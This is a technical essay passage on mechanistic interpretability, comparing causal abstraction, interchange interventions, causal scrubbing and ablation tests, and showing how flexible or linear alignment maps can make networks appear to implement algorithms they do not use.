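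*Causal Abstraction* gives a more general measure with three adjustable parts: how to measure the similarity of two states, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the results. The results are usually averaged, but one can take the worst case instead. In the answer-key model, if the flag is on in one run in a thousand, an algorithm that only multiplies can have an excellent average score, but its worst-case score would show that it fails completely on some inputs.

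Intermediate scores are particularly hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then searched each of its 12 layers for partial sums. Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other two, but not perfectly. A score of 80 per cent there could mean that the network adds the first two numbers on most inputs and does something else on the rest, or that it uses the same imprecise process on every input. Only in the first case would some runs use different reasoning from others. Pîslar and colleagues favour that explanation and combine several algorithms, each for its own set of inputs.

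### From a network to a pair of runs

All these definitions relate a network to an algorithm. They don't say when one run matches another, so we have to derive that step. Fix one algorithm, one alignment map and two inputs, *x* and *x*′. The two runs match, relative to that algorithm and map, if:

1. in each run, the map turns the activations into the values that the algorithm computes for that input, and
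2. for every intermediate variable, moving its value from the run on *x*′ into the run on *x* has the effect that the algorithm predicts, and so does moving it from the run on *x* into the run on *x*′.

The second condition appears in earlier work. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls two inputs that satisfy it "interchange-consistent", and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses swaps in both directions to find the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm describes a network. Both papers use the test to find where an interpretation works. Treating it as a criterion for whether two runs count as the same reasoning is a further inference.

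The two runs of the equality network meet the criterion. The map gives the right values in both runs. The table shows one of the four swaps, and the other three also give the predicted result. Moving B2 from the run on 1, 0, 0, 0 into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1 makes all four first-layer units 0, so C becomes 1. In the other direction, moving B1 also makes all four units 0, and moving B2 makes them 1, 0, 0, 1. C becomes 1 in both cases.

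A pair of runs can also pass the test even if the swapped units have no effect on the output. For example, on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 0, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0 in both runs, so the algorithm predicts that no swap will change the output. When two runs have the same intermediate values, a match is weak evidence unless we also swap values between each of them and other runs.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 are each true or false, and it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. When they searched for the final answer at an intermediate layer, the best map was about 78 per cent accurate. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether o1 and o2 were both true. Using this map, swaps within either group usually succeeded, but swaps between the groups often failed.

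The network was tracking only o3 at that location. When o1 and o2 are not both true, the answer equals o3, so swapping o3 has the same effect as swapping the answer. When they are both true, the answer is always true, so swaps within that group should change nothing, and they pass. Swaps between the two groups can fail, because o3 can be false when o1 and o2 make the answer true. Li and colleagues fixed the algorithm by giving "o1 and o2" its own variable.

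Even if run 1 matches run 2 and run 2 matches run 3, a swap between runs 1 and 3 can still fail. Li and colleagues therefore require every pair in a set of runs to match before they say the whole set matches. Finding the largest such set is too slow in general, so they use an approximate search and accept sets in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs match.

### One algorithm for both runs of the answer-key model

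We can now apply the criterion to the version of the answer-key model that both multiplies and looks up the answer in the key in every run. In one run, the flag is off and the problem is 17 × 24, with partial products 68 and 340. In the other, the flag is on and the problem is 31 × 12, with partial products 62 and 310. The key is correct, so the answers are 408 and 372.

The first algorithm only multiplies. It computes the two partial products and adds them. The map can find all the right values in both runs, because the model computes them even when it doesn't use them. The table shows what happens when we move the partial products between the runs, along with the predictions of a second algorithm that includes the flag.

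| Run that we alter | Value moved in | Multiplication predicts | Algorithm with flag predicts | Model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag off, 17 × 24 | First partial product, 62 | 402 | 402 | 402 |
| Flag off, 17 × 24 | Second partial product, 310 | 378 | 378 | 378 |
| Flag on, 31 × 12 | First partial product, 68 | 378 | 372 | 372 |
| Flag on, 31 × 12 | Second partial product, 340 | 402 | 372 | 372 |

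The two runs don't match relative to multiplication. Swaps into the flag-off run all succeed, so testing only that direction would have missed the difference. Swaps into the flag-on run all fail. If the model skipped the multiplication whenever the flag was on, the first condition would already fail, because nothing in the flag-on run would correspond to 62 or 310.

The second algorithm also includes the flag and the key's entry as variables. It outputs the entry if the flag is on and adds the partial products if the flag is off. It correctly predicts every result in the table, and the remaining swaps also succeed. Switching the flag on in the first run still gives 408, now from the key, and switching it off in the second still gives 372, now from multiplication. Moving the key's entry from one run to the other leaves the first run's answer at 408 and changes the second's from 372 to 408.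 The two runs therefore match relative to this algorithm, although the first multiplies and the second copies.

Any two runs with correct answers match under the single-step description in Sun and Toneva's proof, because it has no intermediate values to swap. Pîslar and colleagues call this kind of causal model trivially faithful. They describe a trade-off in which an algorithm with more internal structure gives more information about the network but can be wrong in more ways.

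Whether the two runs match therefore depends on which algorithm we choose, and the algorithm with the flag describes this model most accurately. A match with that algorithm shows that both runs execute the same program, but not that they follow the same path through it, because the answer depends on the partial products in one run and on the key in the other.

Requiring matching runs to depend on the same variables would separate multiplying from copying, even under the algorithm with the flag, but it would also separate runs that hardly anyone would say use different reasoning. In Li and colleagues' logic task, the answer depends on o3 only when o1 and o2 are not both true, so two runs of the same simple formula would count as different if the answer depended on o3 in only one of them.

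## Where do the intervention tests disagree?

Researchers have several related tests that intervene on a network's activations, and the same claim about the same network can pass one test and fail another. When we moved partial products between runs of the answer-key model, we left its flag and key entry unchanged. Replacing those too would have changed some of the results.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as two popular ways to check a causal claim. Another common test is to delete everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the network still does its task.

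### How causal scrubbing works

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by swapping in other activations wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a diagram of a simpler algorithm, and a list matching each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network.

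The hypothesis determines which inputs are interchangeable at each part of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a part that supposedly detects whether the input is even. When the input is even, we can replace this part's activation with its activation on any other even input, and the output shouldn't change. If a part has no counterpart in the algorithm, it supposedly doesn't matter, so we can replace its activation with its activation on any input.

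The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input from the dataset.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and corresponds to a variable, pick a random input on which the algorithm gives that variable the same value as on the reference input.
3. Work out that part's activation in the same way, with new random picks for the parts that feed into it.
4. For parts that supposedly don't matter, use their activations on a random input.
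5. Record the network's performance, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average with that of the intact network.

With 1, 1, 0, 1 as the reference input, the equality network outputs "no" because the first pair is equal and the second is not. We can take h1 and h2 from any input whose first pair is equal, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, and h3 and h4 from any input whose second pair is unequal, such as 0, 1, 1, 0. With these values combined, the network still outputs "no", as it should, although it would output "yes" for either of those two inputs on its own.

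Now suppose the hypothesis is that h1 alone carries B1 and h2 doesn't matter. To test this, we take h2 from a random input. Over all possible picks, the network is right only 11 times in 16, or 69 per cent, where random guessing would score 50. The drop from 100 per cent measures the error in the hypothesis.

Redwood Research scored its hypotheses on a scale where the intact network gets 100 per cent and randomly pairing its outputs with the wrong labels gives 0. It made three claims about how a small model checks whether parentheses balance. Testing the first claim with each of the others in turn gave 88 and 84 per cent. Testing all three together gave 72, because a more specific hypothesis allowed more replacements. Redwood's first hypothesis about how another model continues repeated patterns in text scored 35 per cent, and a corrected version scored 86.

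One of the method's authors later commented that they didn't know what such numbers meant. An explanation that recovers half the performance might be mostly right but missing some minor factors, or basically wrong. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, were more positive about the scores after testing the method on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. They found that the method identified true hypotheses accurately and could measure how wrong a false one was, but that it also had limitations.

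### Rewriting the network

Causal scrubbing lets us rewrite the network's computation in any way that gives the same outputs on the dataset. For example, if we think a component computes some function *f*, we can write its output as *f* plus a remainder, and then scrub the remainder. If *f* is a poor guess, the remainder matters and scrubbing it lowers performance.

But the same permission lets us replace the network with a different computation. If the answer key is correct throughout the dataset, the answer-key model's output always equals the product, so we can redraw the whole model as long multiplication. The hypothesis that the model multiplies then passes perfectly, even for the runs that copy, because the test never intervenes on the model's original parts.

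Adding one input with the flag on and a wrong key would rule out this rewriting but wouldn't solve the general problem. Any two networks with the same outputs on the dataset have the same permitted rewritings, so a hypothesis that passes for one also passes for the other once it is suitably redrawn. Causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish algorithms only if we also require the new diagram to keep the network's own parts, though it may split or regroup them. Causal abstraction needs limits on translations for much the same reason.

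### Adding a number and taking it away

Even modest rewritings can change the result. Suppose part of a network computes

y = a + n − n,

where *n* is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the others. Someone claims that only *a* matters. To test this when *a* is 3, we have to decide what to do with the two *n* terms.

| Treatment of the two *n* terms | Value of y | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 3 | Yes |
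| Set both to 0, or both to their average of 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Take both from the same random input | 3 | Yes |
| Take each from its own random input | 3, 13 or −7 | No |

Redwood Research use one random input for all the unimportant parts that feed into the same place, so that the result doesn't depend on whether we draw a layer's output as one part or several. The claim passes when both terms feed directly into y.

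If we write the same calculation in two steps, u = a + n and then y = u − n, the claim fails. One *n* now feeds into u and the other into y, so the algorithm picks a separate random input for each, and the two *n* terms no longer cancel. Whether the claim passes therefore depends on how we group the terms, and the rules for rewriting allow both versions.

The two ways of resampling test different claims. Resampling both terms from one input tests whether the output depends on the value of *n*, and shows that it doesn't. Resampling them from separate inputs tests whether the output depends on the two terms being equal, and shows that it does. Someone who only wants to know what information determines the answer can ignore *n*, but an engineer who plans to remove one of the terms can't ignore it.

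The result in this example also depends on whether we judge each output or an average. With separate resampling, y is 3 half the time, 13 a quarter of the time and −7 a quarter of the time, which averages to 3. If we compare only the average value of y with the intact network's, the claim passes. If we average the squared errors instead, the intact network scores 0 and the scrubbed one 50, so the claim fails. Causal scrubbing compares averages, usually of the network's loss (a measure of its error), so a hypothesis can pass if replacements help on some inputs as much as they hurt on others. Interchange intervention accuracy prevents this cancellation by checking each output before averaging.

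Separate resampling can make a network look better than it is. Suppose the right answer is *a*, but the network computes a + m + m, where *m* is 5 or −5. The intact network is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. If we resample the two *m* terms separately, they cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 50. Redwood Research lists this as one of the ways a false hypothesis can score too well.

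### Deleting the rest of the network

Redwood Research objects to testing a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero or to its average value. Doing so can put the network into states unlike any it reaches in use, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation it relies on. Resampling gives each part values it would normally have, but unrelated to the current input.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues defend the use of averages in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code, keeping most weights fixed at zero, then found small circuits for particular tasks and tested each one by setting everything outside it to its average value. They admit that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, and that the test was much harder to pass when they gave the supposedly irrelevant parts arbitrary values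 from real runs.

They reply that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on the parts in those states, and that such states should usually make a circuit look worse, not better. They also deleted only the circuit, which ruined the network's performance, as it should if the circuit is needed.

Gao and colleagues think that swapping activations between paired prompts has a different weakness. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so swapping within the pair can't reveal the part of the network that copies the name. Similarly, if we compare two runs by swapping only between them, we can't learn whether they depend on something they have in common.

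*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit's score can change substantially with the method of deletion. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results also depend on the performance measure and on which inputs supply the replacements, and researchers often don't state these choices.

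### Predicting a change and predicting no change

Causal scrubbing, unlike an interchange intervention, never changes the value of any of the algorithm's variables, so we can check only that performance doesn't fall. It therefore can't test a hypothesis that leaves us no activations to replace.

Suppose someone claims that h1 and h2 together store all four input bits, that h3 and h4 store another copy, and that the equality network computes its answer from the first copy. Causal scrubbing can then take replacement activations only from an input with the same four bits, which is the reference input itself. The activations don't change, so the claim gets a perfect score.

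An interchange intervention refutes the claim. If the claim were true, moving h1 and h2 from the run on 1, 0, 0, 0 into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1 would make the network give the answer for 1, 0, 0, 0, which is "no". The network answers "yes" instead.

Causal scrubbing is also stricter in that it can give the same part different values in different places. In the two-step version of the cancelling example, it gave *u* one value of *n* and *y* another. An interchange intervention that overwrites *n* changes it in both places, so the terms still cancel.

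Both tests usually compare only the final outputs, so they can miss steps in the proposed algorithm that the network doesn't perform, if those steps don't affect the output. For example, Chalmers's machine that always outputs zero would pass either test for an algorithm that checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. The full definition of causal abstraction also compares intermediate values, which helps as long as the alignment map doesn't itself work out whether the number is prime.

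### Which values can we insert?

Lorenz and Tull distinguish constructive abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree whatever values we set, from interchange abstraction, which requires this only for values that some input produces. In one of their examples, a petition has 99 voters and the simpler model records only the number of "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33. If no input ever leads a whole group to vote "yes", an interchange test never checks that case, but constructive abstraction still requires the right result there.

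Chalmers's argument favours the stricter requirement, because a system can match a computation on the combinations of states that normally occur without implementing it. But an unusual state may set off a process that the network never otherwise uses, which would tell us little about how it normally reaches its answers.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a small example of this. A network sorts its inputs into classes A and B, and one of its hidden units stays at 0 for every natural input. The experimenters take the average difference in activations between the two classes and add it to the activations for a class-B input. The network now answers A, as intended, but only because the silent unit has switched on, which never happens for real class-A inputs.

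Using only borrowed values doesn't fully avoid the problem, because individually normal values can form an abnormal combination. In the equality network, h1 and h2 are never both 1, but borrowing them from different runs can make them so. The same paper proves that swapping single coordinates between enough runs eventually produces activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes. A more cautious test would check one step of the algorithm at a time and never pass the altered values on to later steps. But it would accept an explanation that mentions only one of two duplicate mechanisms, since each step of that explanation is correct.

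Keeping activations close to natural ones may be a poor test of which interventions to allow. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching one off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on it. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the successful interventions that depended on a hidden pathway.

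A better method was to keep later units within the ranges they have in natural runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but much less well when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural ranges. That is reassuring about those models, but Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved for cases where every unit stays within its range.

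### Four tests of the answer-key model

This example uses the version of the answer-key model that both multiplies and looks up the key in every run. The flag is on for half the inputs, and the key is always correct. Someone claims that the model multiplies and that the flag and the key don't matter.

| Test | Flag and key entry | Result with flag off | Result with flag on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move partial products between runs | Left alone | As predicted | Not as predicted |
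| Delete the rest, using zeros | Both 0 | Correct | Correct |
| Delete the rest, using averages | 0.5 and the average entry | Almost always wrong | Almost always wrong |
| Causal scrubbing | From one random input | Correct about half the time | Correct about half the time |

The claim passes the deletion test completely if deleted values are replaced with zeros. Setting the flag to 0 makes the model multiply in every run, including those where the original copied. If deleted values are replaced with averages, the model gives a mixture of the product and the average entry. If the average entry is 500, its answer to 17 × 24 is 454, halfway between 408 and 500.

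The check that Gao and colleagues add would reveal the mistake. If we delete the multiplication by setting the product to 0, the flag-off run gives 0 but the flag-on run still gives 408.

Causal scrubbing correctly detects something wrong with the claim, but it doesn't show which runs are responsible. It takes the flag from a random input, so half the time the model copies the answer to some other problem, whatever the original flag was. We could scrub the runs with the flag on separately from those with it off, but we would first have to know that the flag was important. The claim would then pass with the flag off and fail with it on. Under interchange interventions, the claim fails on the runs that copy, so these interventions are more useful for comparing two particular runs.

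An algorithm that includes the flag and the key passes all four tests. But the key is always correct here, so the key entry always equals the product. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, so it would accept the part that stores the key entry as storing the product. We would need some examples with wrong keys to distinguish them.

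### A common definition

Lorenz and Tull give a single definition that covers several of these notions. They start from the questions we can ask about a model, such as what it would output if we set a certain variable, and require the answers for the network, once translated, to match those for the algorithm. Constructive and interchange abstraction follow the same rule but allow different questions. The definition also covers abstractions that use rotated activations and those that compare several hypothetical situations at once.

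They also prove that these relations can be chained. If an intermediate model is an abstraction of the network, and the algorithm is an abstraction of that model for the matching questions, then the algorithm is also an abstraction of the network. Researchers can therefore check a complicated explanation in stages.

The common definition makes it easier to see what two tests disagree about, but it doesn't determine which one to use. In the cancelling example, we still have to decide whether to test what happens when the two *n* terms differ. An exact definition also doesn't tell us how to score a network that only roughly fits it.

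## Can a network pass these tests for an algorithm it does not use?

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm only through an alignment map, and researchers usually search for a map that makes the swaps succeed. If they have enough maps to choose from, they may find one that works even though the network doesn't use the algorithm. Allowing only simple maps doesn't remove the problem, because even a linear map can make a network appear to use a variable that plays no part in its ordinary runs.

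### A map that does the algorithm's work

The theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved about unrestricted maps applies to any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, each possible output can be reached by some setting of the activations.
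4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

Under these assumptions, there is a one-to-one map for which every interchange intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this an even stronger triviality argument than the ones that began with Putnam.

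The first four assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost surely holds for language models with random starting weights, in line with Nikolaou and colleagues' result. The third can fail, because some language models have tokens they can't output whatever their activations are, but this seems rare.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. If we can list the inputs, we can also list the states the layer reaches. There are more real numbers than any list can hold, so we can choose new coordinates in which each coordinate has a different value for every state on the list. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state. We assign each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate and use it to look up the value the algorithm would compute for that variable.

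This trick works even under Chalmers's requirement, although an interchange intervention combines coordinates from different runs. No ordinary run produces such a combination, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts, and we choose those. There are always enough of them to give each combination its own activations, which keeps the map one-to-one.

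Suppose a network only ever copies its answers from a correct key, and someone claims that it adds two partial products. We label one coordinate "first partial product" and another "second partial product". Moving the first from the run on 31 × 12 into the run on 17 × 24 gives a combination that no ordinary run produces. Under the claimed algorithm, the output should be 62 + 340 = 402, so we map this combination to activations that make the network output 402, such as ones it might have if the key listed 402. The network then gives the output expected under the claim, but we did the addition ourselves when we chose that mapping.

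The fifth assumption limits the trick. If some inputs have a wrong key, the network's outputs on them differ from the products, so the theorem no longer applies to multiplication, though it still applies to every algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network.

### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that a search would find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether a search would succeed by using small reversible neural networks as maps, which they could make more flexible by adding layers or units.

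The first experiment used the equality task on random vectors and a network with three layers of 16 units. Linear maps gave the same pattern as the original experiments with distributed alignment search, in which the equality variables were much harder to find in the third layer. With flexible maps, the pattern disappeared and the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

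Geiger and colleagues reply that these maps were strikingly hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This seems true of only one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Its score stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. The maps for the other algorithms were learnable.

A further task compares two ways of reaching the same answer. The network receives six objects and should answer "true" if

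(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6).

One algorithm works out the two bracketed conditions and then checks whether either is true. Because x3 = x4 appears in both conditions, the other checks it once, checks whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6, and combines the results. With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, especially in later layers, where the first fell to nearly 50 per cent. With flexible maps, both scored almost perfectly, so the test no longer helped to choose between them.

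The results for language models are more surprising. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same name-completion task as Sun and Toneva, where a model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

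The largest model began to do the task about 3,000 steps into its training. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point. The linear map's score followed the model's performance much more closely, which is some evidence that linear maps are less prone to this error.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model doesn't solve it, so it can't implement the algorithm under the full definition, which also covers runs without swaps. But the score counts only runs with swaps, and the search can find a map whose swaps push the model towards the right name, even though the model wouldn't have given that name by itself. A score well above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map has learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even with linear maps.

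### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Flexible maps can carry out the algorithm themselves, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough to solve this problem. The argument uses two kinds of direction in a layer's activations. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that lack it. A steering direction changes the output predictably when we move the activations far enough along it. A parasite feature arises when a map uses a discriminative direction to push the activations along a steering direction, although the network itself doesn't connect the two.

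Their main example is the false rule that, in English, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose we add a unit with no outgoing connections, whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The unit can't affect any output, so the model behaves as before.

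Suppose another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so both runs have a value of −1 along that direction.

| Run | Gender unit | Verb direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 1 | 1 | are |

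A swap under a linear map has the form

new activations = **b** + (**r** · (**s** − **b**)) **w**,

where **b** and **s** are the activations of the base and the source. The map reads a difference along **r** and writes it along **w**. Here **r** is (1, 0), which reads only the gender unit, and **w** is (1, 1), which writes to both. The runs differ by 2 along **r**, so the swap adds 2 to both values of the base. The output changes to "are", and the false rule passes.

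The trick is harder with a rotation, because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A rotation of 45 degrees, halfway between the two directions, would add only 1 to each value and leave the base at 0, 0, on the boundary between "is" and "are". With slightly different starting values, the output would change. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

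The theorem for linear maps requires a discriminative direction, a steering direction that isn't parallel to it, and enough separation between the two groups of inputs. The map must write strongly enough that a swap between the groups always changes the output, but not so strongly that small differences within a group also change it. If the groups are tight and far apart, some strength meets both conditions.

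The proof also seems to require the network's ordinary outputs to agree with the algorithm, because a swap within a group leaves the output unchanged. In the gender example, swapping one feminine subject for another leaves the output as "is", but the false rule predicts "are". We could detect this false rule just by checking ordinary runs, but that check would miss a rule that matches the network's outputs but not how it computes them.

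### The carried digit

Real models don't have an extra unit with no connections, but they may have directions that serve the same purpose. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for them with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the whole layer and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the map made subject gender control verb number on sentences they hadn't used to fit it. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

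Nobody would believe that rule about English, so finding it does little harm. Addition is a more worrying case. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but with 18 and 11 we don't. If a model has a variable for the carry, moving its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The MIB benchmark had proposed this variable as a plausible part of how Llama-3.1-8B adds, but only the slightly more flexible map could find it, not rotations.

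Three further checks suggest that the model doesn't use what the map found. The first removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1 per cent to 98.8, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop doesn't prove that the part was unused, but removing a variable needed for every carry should lower accuracy much more than this.

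The second check was to fit the map to false versions of the rule, in which the carry changed the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All nine false rules passed, with accuracies of at least 96.6 per cent. There is no reason for a carry to add 3 to a sum, so passing with 10 is very weak evidence that the network uses the real rule.

For the third, the researchers moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. They repeated this for a genuine rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs. In that case, the activations for singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

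The second check seems the most convincing. All three cover only the subspace that the map found, so the model might still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the paper doesn't define causal independence precisely. It offers two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient: the features are unrelated in the training data, like gender and verb number, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the boundary at which the other changes the output. We can apply the first condition to English because we know its grammar, but for a variable we have only guessed at, we might not know which features are unrelated.

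### Illusions and rival maps

Parasite features resemble what Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called interpretability illusions in 2024. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe them, these illusions also combine two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other would affect the output but doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. Swapping activity along a direction between the two lets differences in the first change the second. Makelov and colleagues considered such results misleading because they rely on activity that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

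Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that relying on ignored activity isn't wrong in itself. Suppose a network stores a feature in two units, as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers read only the second. The natural direction for the feature runs through both units, so half of any swap along it has no effect, but the network still uses the feature. This seems right. An illusion is a problem because the dormant direction doesn't carry the feature in ordinary runs.

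A parasite feature can exist without a dormant direction. In the gender example, the verb direction is active in ordinary runs, and the activations after the swap may be close to those a plural subject would produce, so a check for unusual activations could miss the parasite feature. The discriminative direction needn't be dormant either, because the model may use gender elsewhere, such as to choose "he" or "she".

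Even a map without this fault may not be the only one that fits. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Some of these alternatives are harmless, because a coarse description and a more detailed one can both be correct. But if two maps disagree about which runs match, that is a problem for comparing runs.

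Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which differences between maps are always harmless. They consider algorithms in which each variable corresponds to its own block of coordinates. Every algorithm that fitted before will still fit if we recode the values within a block in any reversible way, or rearrange the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any other reversible recoding breaks the fit of at least one algorithm, though others may still fit.

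For example, suppose a network has two bits, X1 and X2, and each is a block. We replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 otherwise, and keep X2 as Y2. This loses no information. But to set X1 to 0, we now have to copy Y2 into Y1, so the value we write depends on the other bit instead of being fixed. The same thing happened in the second circuit for the equality task, where we had to work out B2 from D1 and D2 together.

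If two searches find maps that differ only within blocks, every swap of a whole block will have the same result under both maps, so the same runs will match. If one map mixes the blocks of the other, two runs may match under one map but not the other. If both maps score well on interchange intervention accuracy, the scores won't show which map to use.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They would count any network as implementing any algorithm that fits it under some map, however complicated. They argue that if we want to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one network at one time, it is hard to ask for more than a map that correctly predicts the result of every intervention. They even suggest that the theorem is good news, because its proof gives a method for controlling a network in terms of whichever suitable algorithm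 we choose.

This control is less impressive because we do the calculation ourselves. In the copying example, we work out 402 and then choose activations that make the network output it. Anyone who can do that could choose the output directly, without mentioning partial products. The liberal definition also leaves little to discover about two runs. If the network's outputs are right, both runs fit multiplication, copying and every other algorithm that gives those outputs.

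But Geiger and colleagues think a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do next. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". If we explain this by the equality algorithm, we should expect the child to do the same with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, the original test didn't show what we thought it did. A map that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions.

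One could instead restrict the maps in advance, but Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is one of the things we want to find out. Small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model, but *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that models use more complicated representations than the linear view allows. Preferring the simplest map has the same difficulty as Millhouse's criterion, because there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

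Prediction has the advantage that we can test it without first settling how networks store information.

### Predicting which new answers are right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs helps predict a model's success on unfamiliar ones. They used five tasks, which included completing names as above, recalling facts and following instructions. In one, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two given prices. The familiar prompts give prices in dollars, and one set of unfamiliar prompts gives them in lira. The currency shouldn't affect the answer, but changes like this made the models less accurate.

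Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Take an algorithm that earlier research has supported, and use distributed alignment search to find its intermediate variable on familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new input and record its answer and the value of that variable.
3. Move the value into runs on several familiar inputs, leaving everything else in those runs unchanged.
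4. See how probable the new input's answer becomes in the altered runs. If it is consistently probable, predict that the answer is correct.

If the model processes a new input the way it processed the familiar ones, the intermediate variable should be enough to produce the answer. If the answer depended on something else, such as an odd reaction to the lira sign, moving the variable alone won't reproduce the answer.

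They compared the causal methods with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role. The measure was AUC-ROC, the chance that a method scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On familiar inputs, the causal methods were about as good as confidence or slightly better. They were clearly better on unfamiliar inputs, where counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

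This is good evidence that the variables weren't just products of the search, because a map that only memorised familiar inputs should not have helped with new ones. But Huang and colleagues predict whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it, and a model can reach a right answer in more than one way.

Suppose the answer-key model both multiplies and looks up the key in every run. We find the product's location using runs with the flag off, then test a run on 17 × 24 with the flag on and a correct key. Moving the product, 408, from this run into the flag-off runs makes them output 408, the same answer as the new run. The method correctly predicts that the answer is right, but the new run copied that answer from the key. Only a swap into the flag-on run would reveal the copying.

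### Fitting on some runs and testing on others

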